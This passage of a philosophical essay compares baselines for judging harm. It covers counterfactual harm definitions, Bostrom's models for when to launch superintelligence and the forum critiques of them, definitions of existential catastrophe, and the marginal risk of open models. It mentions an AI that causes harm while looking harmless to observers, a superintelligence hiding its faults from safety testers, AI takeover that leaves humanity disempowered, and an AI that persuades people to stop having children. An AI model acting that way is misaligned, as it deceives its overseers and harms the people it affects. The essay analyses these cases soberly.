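In a hospital where treatment 2 was already standard, a doctor who switched to treatment 1 would be the one doing harm, because some patients would die who would have lived on treatment 2, even though just as many others would be saved. A harm-averse system would keep whichever treatment was already in use. The formula therefore has a status quo bias, unless there is an independent reason to choose the existing treatment as the default.

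Richens, Beard and Thompson also applied the definition to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a strong aversion to harm (λ = 100) reduced it to 17.3 mg. They found that a somewhat lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. This is the most practical result in the research on harm, because a small change in the objective made a large difference to a decision that doctors face. However, the result came from a statistical model, and nobody tested the lower dose on patients.

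Aversion to harm also differs from aversion to risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80, and her AI assistant finds a trade that would add $10 to her return whatever happens. An assistant averse to risk may shrink or cancel her investment instead, since the trade leaves the variability of her return unchanged. An assistant averse to harm never lowers her expected return, because it doesn't count losses that the market would have caused anyway as harm it caused.

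*Counterfactual harm* proves a more general result about systems whose objectives depend only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, as they do in standard machine learning. Under fairly mild assumptions, there is always some change in the environment after which such a system will choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it in the new environment. The theorem does not show that these changes are common. To avoid the harmful actions, a system needs a causal model good enough to tell what would have happened otherwise, and such a model is hard to build when a change affects the whole world.

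### A default level of welfare instead

Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, nobody can do harm by taking the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm. But the patient was clearly harmed, whether or not anyone was to blame. This is a strong objection to using the guidelines as the default, though making "no drug" the default would avoid it in this case.

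Their own definition requires that the outcome fall below the default level and that the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They use "cause" in a technical sense, which they illustrate with a military drone that has to choose between two camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels about to massacre them. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees, who would have died at the rebels' hands if it had done nothing.

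A plain comparison with inaction shows no harm, as it did for the arms trader. Beckers and colleagues allow us to hold some actual facts fixed while we change the action. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb did so first. If we keep that fact and remove the bomb, the refugees live. The bomb therefore caused their deaths, and if being alive is the default, the drone harmed them.

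This matches most people's judgment better but is harder to calculate. Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but expect real cases to need only a few variables. *Counterfactual harm* replies that their definition can't handle continuous quantities such as drug doses, and that it sometimes finds harm where there was none. An inquiry into one car crash can manage with a few variables, but a system choosing doses for thousands of patients needs a definition it can compute. Neither definition is easy to apply to an AI that remakes an economy, because somebody would first have to write down the causal model.

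More recently, Bellot, Richens and Everitt used these definitions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) to study how well outsiders can judge the harm a system expects to cause. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observe it. They conclude that people can use its behaviour there to narrow down how much harm it expects to cause, relative to a baseline decision, but not to determine the exact amount.

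In the example of the two treatments, an observer who knew only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment could work out that the expected harm is at most 0.2, since 20% die after treatment. It could be zero if all of those patients would have died anyway. The two treatments would look identical in the hospital's records, so a system could give a treatment that it predicted would kill one patient in ten who would otherwise have recovered, and still look just like a system that harmed nobody.

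## Superintelligence timing when the status quo is itself deadly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the people who would die without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, as well as those it might kill. He prefers to compare building it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The operation could kill the patient, but without it he can expect to live only a few more months.

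The roulette analogy treats the status quo as safe and unchanging, since a person who declines to play stays healthy, whereas the surgery analogy treats it as getting worse, since a heart patient who declines surgery will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, which Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure if it did what people wanted. These deaths are a large part of background risk, the death and disaster that would continue if nobody ever built the new technology. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

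He made an earlier version of this point in 2005, in a fable about a dragon that stands for ageing and eats thousands of people a day. People have put up with the dragon for so long that many of them defend the arrangement, and when they finally kill it with a missile, the king regrets not starting sooner. The missile carries no risk of killing everyone it was meant to save, whereas the 2026 paper is mostly about how much risk of that kind would be worth taking.

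### The highest risk worth taking

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching gives existing people more expected years if:

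(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Some readers took the 97% as a recommendation. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. The figure also depends on valuing a year in the 34th century as much as next year. If each year instead counts 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in his later models, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years at full value, the 40 years are worth about 18, and the limit under his formula is 44%.

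The model also omits outcomes worse than death. The commenter cousin_it argued that powerful people might build an AI that obeyed only them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a life in servitude lasted as long as the life that success would bring, and was as bad as that life was good, each 1% chance of servitude would cancel a 1% chance of success.

### How long to wait

A heart patient may do better to wait for a safer operation. Bostrom's next model asks how long people should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. During the wait, existing people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year (one in 40). After a successful launch, the rate drops to m₁, or 0.07%. Meanwhile p, the chance that a launch would kill everyone, shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until:

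p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once p falls to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but during that year about 2% of people would die who would have survived an immediate launch.

In the model, the best wait before launch is short if the risk falls very quickly or very slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 99% a year, waiting about a year is enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best, because people would die faster than the odds improved. The longest waits come at rates in between, such as 9.4 years when the risk falls by 10% a year.

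The table shows how Bostrom's further assumptions change the best delay at 10% annual progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only expected years count | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
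| Life is twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years bring diminishing returns | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries far more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. If that life would be much better, discounting starts to shorten the wait too, because an impatient person wants the good life to begin soon. But quality can shorten the wait only so far, because once life before the launch counts for almost nothing in comparison, all that matters is the chance of reaching the launch and surviving it. With 3% discounting and 10% annual progress, under Bostrom's equations, it is never best to launch while the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterward.

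The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom takes his measure of this caution from health economics, and it is fairly mild. Someone with this level of caution would take the bet if the chance of winning were just over 60%. Many people would surely want better odds, and for them the delays would be longer.

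### Priority to the worse off

Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer one. A planner who gives extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarians recommend, would therefore tend to launch earlier. Bostrom finds that in poor countries, shorter life expectancy outweighs the extra time that a younger population would otherwise have.

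The effect depends on what makes a person's lifespan unfortunate. The old get extra weight if the misfortune is having few years left, while the young get it if the misfortune is having lived only a few years so far. Bostrom argues against the second idea with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and it seems wrong to say that the younger child has a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

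The wait would become much longer if a life were complete by about seventy, so that nobody gained much from living to 1,000. The young would then have a great deal to lose from a failed launch and little to gain from a successful one beyond a normal lifespan. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He and Ord had already used the reversal test against similar doubts about longer lives. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but much weaker evidence that they would risk everyone's life for another thousand years.

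The prioritarian argument also assumes that the worse off would receive the new treatments. One commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live for 1,400 years. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

### A short pause at the end

Safety researchers can't test superintelligence before anyone has built it, so progress may not be steady. Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into the periods before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, though he doesn't distinguish AGI sharply from superintelligence. Before it arrives, researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with. Once AGI exists, they can study the real system before anyone deploys it widely, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5%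 or 10% for five years, and 2% from then on.

Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk that launching it kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, just long enough to benefit from the two fastest periods of research. The risk at launch would still be about 20%.

If the planner can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in the model is often to hurry. In a scenario where AGI would normally take 20 years and the risk starts at 50%, it is best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

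The advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has observed. Researchers would learn something from having the real system, but they might learn much less if it was good at hiding its faults. The model also assumes that the only downside of racing to AGI is losing years of slower research, and that racing doesn't make the first system more dangerous. A company that had rushed through 20 years' worth of progress might also find it hard to pause when the time came.

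Bostrom's version with safety tests is more cautious because it replaces a fixed date with a rule for responding to evidence. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, and the planner waits longer after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge will act on the results.

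He also lists ways real pauses could go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to secret or military projects, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up some of its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause would end too soon if the leader is only a few months ahead and the system needs two more years of work.

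### Risks that accumulate and risks met once

Ageing, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are accumulating risks, because a person's chance of having died from them grows with each year of exposure. A failed launch of superintelligence is a transition risk, which people face once, when they move from one situation to another. Waiting always increases exposure to accumulating risks, but it reduces a transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer.

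A small annual risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If nothing else could ever reduce that risk, almost any transition that might end it would eventually be worth attempting.

How long to wait before launching superintelligence depends on whether we are trying to save individuals or humanity. In Bostrom's model, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but humanity's annual chance of extinction is far smaller because younger people usually outlive those who die of old age. Suppose the annual extinction risk is 0.1%, a successful launch would eliminate that risk, and safety research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait until the launch risk fell to about 1%, while someone maximising the expected years of existing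 people would launch at 19%. If the launch risk started at 20%, the first person would wait 29 years and the second eight months.

Accumulating risks may also get worse as AI improves. Bostrom expects that systems just short of AGI could help people make bioweapons or destabilise governments, and he finds that pauses should be somewhat shorter if death rates double when AGI arrives. He also mentions wars and pandemics from which civilisation would eventually recover. These might matter little over a million years but would devastate the people alive at the time. These risks are a reason to keep a pause short once the dangerous period has begun, and also a reason not to hurry into that period.

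### Death rates without superintelligence

Most of Bostrom's models assume that people will keep dying at the present rate until the launch, but medicine might improve without superintelligence. In one scenario with a 50% starting risk, he lets death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI exists. The best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. He also imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face in ten years.

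A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions considerably. Others proposed cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. But he said that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone uses cryonics, even though there is some chance that it already works.

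The death rate in Bostrom's models is doubtful even without a breakthrough. He turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. The real rate is below 0.8% a year, because most people are still far from old age. If we use 0.8% in his formula, with a starting risk of 20% and 10% annual progress, the best delay rises from eight months to almost 11 years. The exact answer would be slightly lower, since today's population would age and die faster during the wait. But many of the short delays in his tables come from assuming that people will die much sooner than they probably will.

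### Counting only people who already exist

Bostrom says he counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for another paper. "Everyone dies" can then describe two very different events. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, mostly in old age, and their descendants will carry on, whereas if a launch fails, there will be no descendants. The surgery analogy leaves out this difference, because when a heart patient dies in surgery, his descendants survive.

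A commenter called habryka compared Bostrom's perspective to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others he kills. He also asked what it would have implied for earlier generations. If people in 1800 had been offered an even chance of 1,400 more years of life or immediate extinction, they should have accepted under Bostrom's simplest model, and human history might well have ended then.

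Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this perspective as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all the people now alive could expect happy lives. Habryka seems right, and even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to the models.

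Another commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The commenter called this method crude because it assumes that people use the whole 10% on waiting, but it shows that a little generosity is enough to overturn the case for launching almost at once.

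The same models treat a 20% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 20% of people for certain. A commenter pointed out that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children. Yet most people would find it monstrous to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the expected deaths are the same, and that some people would also object to such unequal outcomes. The first answer might help defend a government that merely fails to stop a launch, but it is much less help in defending the developer who carries one out.

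People alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit noted that they may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom considers love between relatives. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he wants an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. But no opposing wish cancels out the wish for the world to survive. Bostrom accepts that people have this wish but says it belongs in the analysis he postponed. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. His objection is fair, because he is someone who already exists.

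### One operation for eight billion patients

A heart patient normally decides for himself whether to have surgery. Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's preferences and puts a utilitarian planner in charge. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, including the patient. This is a good answer for one patient, but launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including those who had refused.

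People with different life expectancies can have conflicting interests. With 3% discounting, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with 8 expected years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below about 80%. For a person with 70 years left, the limit is about 31%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would be a good bet for the first person but a bad one for the second, and we can't conclude from the average of their prospects that either may impose the choice on the other.

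Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would refuse to take seriously the question of what chance of being killed by AI they would accept in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey to support this, and opinions might change if life-extending treatments came to seem real. But a survey would be easy to run, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

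Häggström and Kulveit both worry that people will use the paper to argue for haste and ignore its conditions. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he admitted in the comments that such misuse was plausible. Häggström thinks disclaimers are not enough, and that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis before the one that includes future generations. Publishing part of a larger argument is normal in philosophy, but in his conclusion Bostrom presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without repeating that this depends on whose interests count.

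Supporters of an early launch could compare themselves to Shiffrin's rescuer, who breaks an unconscious person's arm to save them from something worse. If death from ageing is a harm like any other, they would be preventing a harm, unlike the donor of the gold, whose gift only conferred a benefit. But the rescuer acts without consent because the person can't give it, whereas most of the people whose lives a launch would put at risk can give or refuse consent.

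## What an existential catastrophe is a loss from

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence count only people who are already alive. Most writing about existential catastrophe, including his own, counts everyone who might ever live, so it measures a disaster mainly by the future it would prevent. By that measure, an existential catastrophe could occur even if life improved for everybody.

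### From extinction to expected value

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, however horrible it was, because humanity could recover. His 2013 definition, which the review *Extinction of the human species* still uses, covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of our potential for "desirable future development". Neither definition mentions present conditions. In the sealed-housing table, the row for the best policy is the closest match, since potential also concerns the best that could happen rather than anything people have had.

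Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, explain why a definition of existential catastrophe limited to extinction, though simpler, would miss too much. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and prevents any rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage.

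Bostrom's definition works here. It is less clear how the definition applies to a regime that people have a slight chance of escaping, because if they do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. They call an event that greatly raises expected value, such as an escape from the regime, an "existential eucatastrophe".

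Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value, which changes the baseline. They read Bostrom as comparing us with the best future we could reach, whereas expected value also accounts for everything that might go wrong on the way.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three meanings of "potential". If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing could destroy it. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave the best possible future as good as before, and even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble everyone. If potential means how well things would go if humanity always acted for the best, the definition excludes disasters caused by people acting badly. She prefers to interpret potential as expected value, so she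 suggests dropping the word "potential" from the official definition.

On her own definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. To calculate a fraction we need a zero point, and she uses immediate, painless extinction. Leaving aside permanence, an event counts if:

(expected value now − expected value given the event) > α × (expected value now − expected value given extinction)

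Greaves says that α, the fraction that counts as large, could reasonably be 90% or 50%. She also distinguishes what an event causes from what it reveals. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and its subjects find out years later. The catastrophe was the takeover, even though their hopes collapse only when they find out. She gets this result by calculating "expected value given the event" from what the event would bring about, ignoring what it would be evidence of.

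### Three futures

The choice between these baselines matters most for futures in which people survive. In an invented example, extinction scores 0, a future that stays at today's level for as long as humanity lasts scores 1, the best attainable future scores 100, and the expected value of the future is 40.

| Future | Value | Compared with today's level | Compared with the expected future | Compared with the best attainable |
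|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stagnation at today's level | 1 | No change | 97.5% lost | 99% lost |
| People live well, but AI holds nearly all resources | 5 | Five times as good | 87.5% lost | 95% lost |
| Earth is uninhabitable, but people thrive elsewhere | 90 | Ninety times as good | More than doubled | 10% lost |

Stagnation loses nothing compared with today's level, but compared with potential it is almost as bad as extinction. Most people would find that hard to believe, since extinction would kill eight billion people and stagnation would let them carry on as usual. A partial answer is that a catastrophe has to be an event. Greaves thinks it natural, though not compulsory, to say that never settling space is not an event, but she accepts that an event which made settlement far less likely could be an existential catastrophe. On this view, if people simply never left the Earth,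 there would be no catastrophe, but if they signed an unbreakable treaty against leaving, there might be one, even though they would live the same lives in both cases.

The second future comes from Vladimir Nesov, who argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that something like it is likely if companies build AGI soon. He thinks AI systems might care about us slightly, much as we probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it was easy and safe. They would have no use for people, so they would have no reason to mistreat us as farms mistreat animals. Life could be as good as our share of the resources allowed, but that share would be only a sliver of the about 4 billion galaxies within reach. No human could ever grow into a mind as powerful as the leading AIs, and in the very distant future, as resources ran out, human lives and civilisations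 would have to shrink or end sooner.

A commenter objected that this outcome is fragile, because AI systems that valued us slightly less would let us die out, and systems that valued us slightly more would share power.

If the balance held, most people alive today would probably be delighted with the result. In the table it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90% and the comparison is with the expected future. Whether it counts also depends on how likely it already was. Suppose there is a 90% chance of Nesov's future, worth 5, and a 10% chance of the best one, worth 100. Expected value is then 14.5, and an AI takeover that made Nesov's future certain would destroy 66% of it. If the chance of Nesov's future was already 99%, expected value would be only 5.95, and the takeover would destroy 16%. So when loss is measured from the expected future, an outcome can stop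 counting as a catastrophe because it was already very likely. Greaves makes the general point that an almost certain outcome is close to being the status quo. Someone who thinks humanity has lost the galaxies whether or not the loss was expected will prefer to measure from potential.

It also matters what the AI systems do with the other galaxies. Greaves thinks another kind of being could replace humanity without this being a catastrophe, provided it is also intelligent and sentient. On her view, very little value might be lost if the AI systems filled the universe with flourishing minds. Nesov doesn't count alien AI systems as part of humanity's future unless that future would endorse them on reflection, so he would still regard most of those galaxies as lost to us.

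Greaves uses the third future to explain why a definition shouldn't mention the Earth. If people or their successors lived equally good lives on other planets, she thinks the absence of people on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe, because location has no moral importance in itself. Baum and Owe would disagree, since they want to preserve the Earth as well as its inhabitants. So would someone who accepts Cohen's principle about keeping valuable things. For them, comparing this future with today by welfare alone leaves out the main loss.

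The comparison with potential is also barely affected by how people left. Suppose that 4 billion people died in the evacuation. That would be the worst event in history, but it would hardly change the total number of people who could ever live. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might live over the next 10 million years, and 4 billion is less than a thousandth of 1% of that. We therefore can't conclude that a change is acceptable just because it isn't an existential catastrophe.

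### Utopias that fall short

Even a future without such a disaster might achieve very little of what was possible. In an essay in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. There is no war, hardly any animals suffer, and the Earth is a natural paradise. They argue that this society could still be much less valuable than the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

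One reason is size, since a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them, yet nobody in the solar system would feel anything was missing. Another is the treatment of digital minds, which might vastly outnumber people. If people owned them and used them like ordinary software, most of the population could be much worse off than it might have been. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and fill the future with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom.

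MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the future's value as a product of many factors, so that doing badly on one can ruin the whole. If there were ten factors and a society scored 80% on each, it would achieve 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. They add that most people since the invention of farming have lived amid serious wrongs, such as slavery, that often didn't seem wrong at the time, even to the victims. This is a good reason not to judge a society by its inhabitants' satisfaction, for much the same reason that Pauly didn't rely on fisheries scientists' memories.

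MacAskill roughly estimates that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a future in which we survive will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible future. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This calculation compares the size of the two problems but not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill thinks that improving surviving futures may be harder, and he regards this as the strongest objection to his approach.

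The claim that utopia falls so far short has an uncomfortable implication, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define quantities of value by gambles, with extinction at zero. If common-sense utopia has 10% of the value of the best future, then an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed utopia. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious even for a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future. They reply that one can think a gamble has more value without thinking it right to take, since it may be wrong to impose such risks on other people. That is fair, but many people would also dislike the gamble if nobody had chosen it, and on this definition of value their dislike is evidence that common-sense utopia has more than 10% of the best future's value.

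One way to respect that reluctance is to say that value has an upper limit and an ordinary utopia comes close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine views with such a limit but conclude that, on most plausible views, the best futures are still hard to reach.

### Catastrophe or success

If surviving futures differ this much, avoiding catastrophe can't be the only aim. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do the most impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule with the example of a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would make civilisation more authoritarian and reduce its value by 5% at all future times.

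The essay splits the value of an action into two parts. Its baseline is an action that wastes the time or money available, so it is a form of no-action baseline. If a surviving future is worth 100 without the world government and extinction is worth 0, the calculation is:

- Gain from a better chance of avoiding catastrophe: (1.00 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Change in the value of the future that follows: 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5

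The total is −4, but Maxipok recommends the world government because it considers only the first part.

Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or about as good as the best. One reason Bostrom gave to expect this is that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough. It argues against the idea with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he doesn't change his mind.

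A supporter of Bostrom's idea could say that very rich people eventually run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish wishes have no natural end, such as the wish to live as long as possible, and people who sincerely want to do good may have mistaken ideas about it and might, for example, use whole galaxies to build temples. Different groups could also divide the universe between them. If one group used half the galaxies well and another wasted the other half, the future would be neither a catastrophe nor a complete success.

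This last possibility seems the most damaging to the division into two kinds of future, because it requires only that nobody wins everything.

### Potential as a standard

Anyone who measures the loss from humanity's potential has to say which kinds of development are desirable. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named* objects that moral views differ too much on this for one term to cover them all. It suggests treating extinction and the collapse of civilisation separately from "plateauing" and "flawed realisation", since people with very different values can agree to prevent the first two. This seems sensible, because a person can oppose extinction without having an opinion about how much of space we should settle.

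*Democratising Risk* describes Bostrom's definitions as techno-utopian and regards the versions based on expected value as very similar. It criticises the view that failing to realise a vast technological future would be a catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, even by exceptional actions. The worry is reasonable, because almost any sacrifice today looks small compared with trillions of future lives. But the definition alone doesn't justify such sacrifices, because someone who accepts its ranking of outcomes can still believe that people have rights.

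MacAskill accepts that we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself toward a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. This advice is useful for deciding what to do next, but it doesn't help us measure how far a particular future falls short of the best one.

Comparing every outcome with potential can also make good outcomes sound like disasters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that if we measure from the most optimistic future, every failure to achieve a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe. A common-sense utopia worth 10 out of a possible 100 would count as a 90% loss. But falling short of the best is ordinarily a missed benefit, as in the example of Batman keeping the golf clubs.

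Measuring loss from expected value avoids calling utopia a catastrophe only for people with modest expectations. Someone who expected a future worth 10 loses nothing when utopia arrives, but someone who confidently expected 100 has to call it a catastrophe. MacAskill reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value and discusses lesser shortfalls separately. This keeps the term close to its ordinary meaning and still lets him say that one utopia is far better than another.

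### Losses without losers

Most of the value in these calculations belongs to people who may never exist, and it is not obvious that never existing would be a loss to them. Suppose an AI system used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died contentedly 120 years later. The philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in people freely choosing this, and held that we have no duty to keep the species going. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

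Narveson and Parfit disagree about whether it is bad for there to be no more people, apart from whatever happens to the people who die. Everyone agrees that a disaster gets worse with each person it kills. For Narveson, there is nothing more to lose once the last person dies. Parfit thought that the last 1% of deaths would make a greater difference than the first 99%, because they would also end everything humanity might have gone on to do. David Benatar, who opposes having children, would condemn the killing but thinks that a world without people would be better than one with them.

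Someone on Narveson's side can still fear extinction by AI more than any other disaster, since it would kill more than eight billion people. The victims might also suffer an unusual despair if they knew that nobody would come after them. But this person has much less reason to mind stagnation, or an AI that keeps the galaxies for itself while people live well. Some people alive now would lose out in those futures, since they might otherwise have lived far longer or grown into more powerful minds. Their losses would be tiny compared with the trillions of lives that Parfit's side would count as lost.

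Parfit's side can reply that a loss doesn't always have to be a loss for someone. The community that used up its resources seemed to choose wrongly, even though its choice left nobody worse off. Samuel Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on adding up future happiness. He argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, so people who value music, friendship or science have a reason to want them to continue after their own deaths. This is a stronger reason to keep humanity going than to fill the universe with people, since a small civilisation could also sustain the things people value.

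Greaves acknowledges that her approach works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. For someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement, the formula can count an event that changes nothing as a catastrophe. If the expected value of the future is −10, extinction is 0 and α is 50%, an event has to lose more than −5 to count, and an event that changes nothing loses 0. Greaves says that people with such views would need another benchmark, and that they would probably still want to call a permanent totalitarian regime a catastrophe. Today's level is one candidate. If a catastrophe were a permanent fall far below it, the regime would count but stagnation and Nesov's future would not. Benatar would presumably object that today's level is already bad.

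## Marginal risk and the tools people already have

A company deciding whether to release another AI model will probably ask what a criminal could do with it that he couldn't already do with a search engine, a textbook or a rival's model. It is less likely to measure the danger against humanity's potential. The risk a model adds to that of existing tools is its marginal risk. The comparison uses a no-action baseline, the world in which the model isn't released, and the result depends heavily on which tools count as existing ones.

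### The dispute over open models

AI researchers worked out the idea in detail during a dispute about open models. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, the numbers it learned in training, and its developer then has little chance of seeing what people do with it. Critics feared that terrorists would use such models to make bioweapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by the risk they add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists their six steps:

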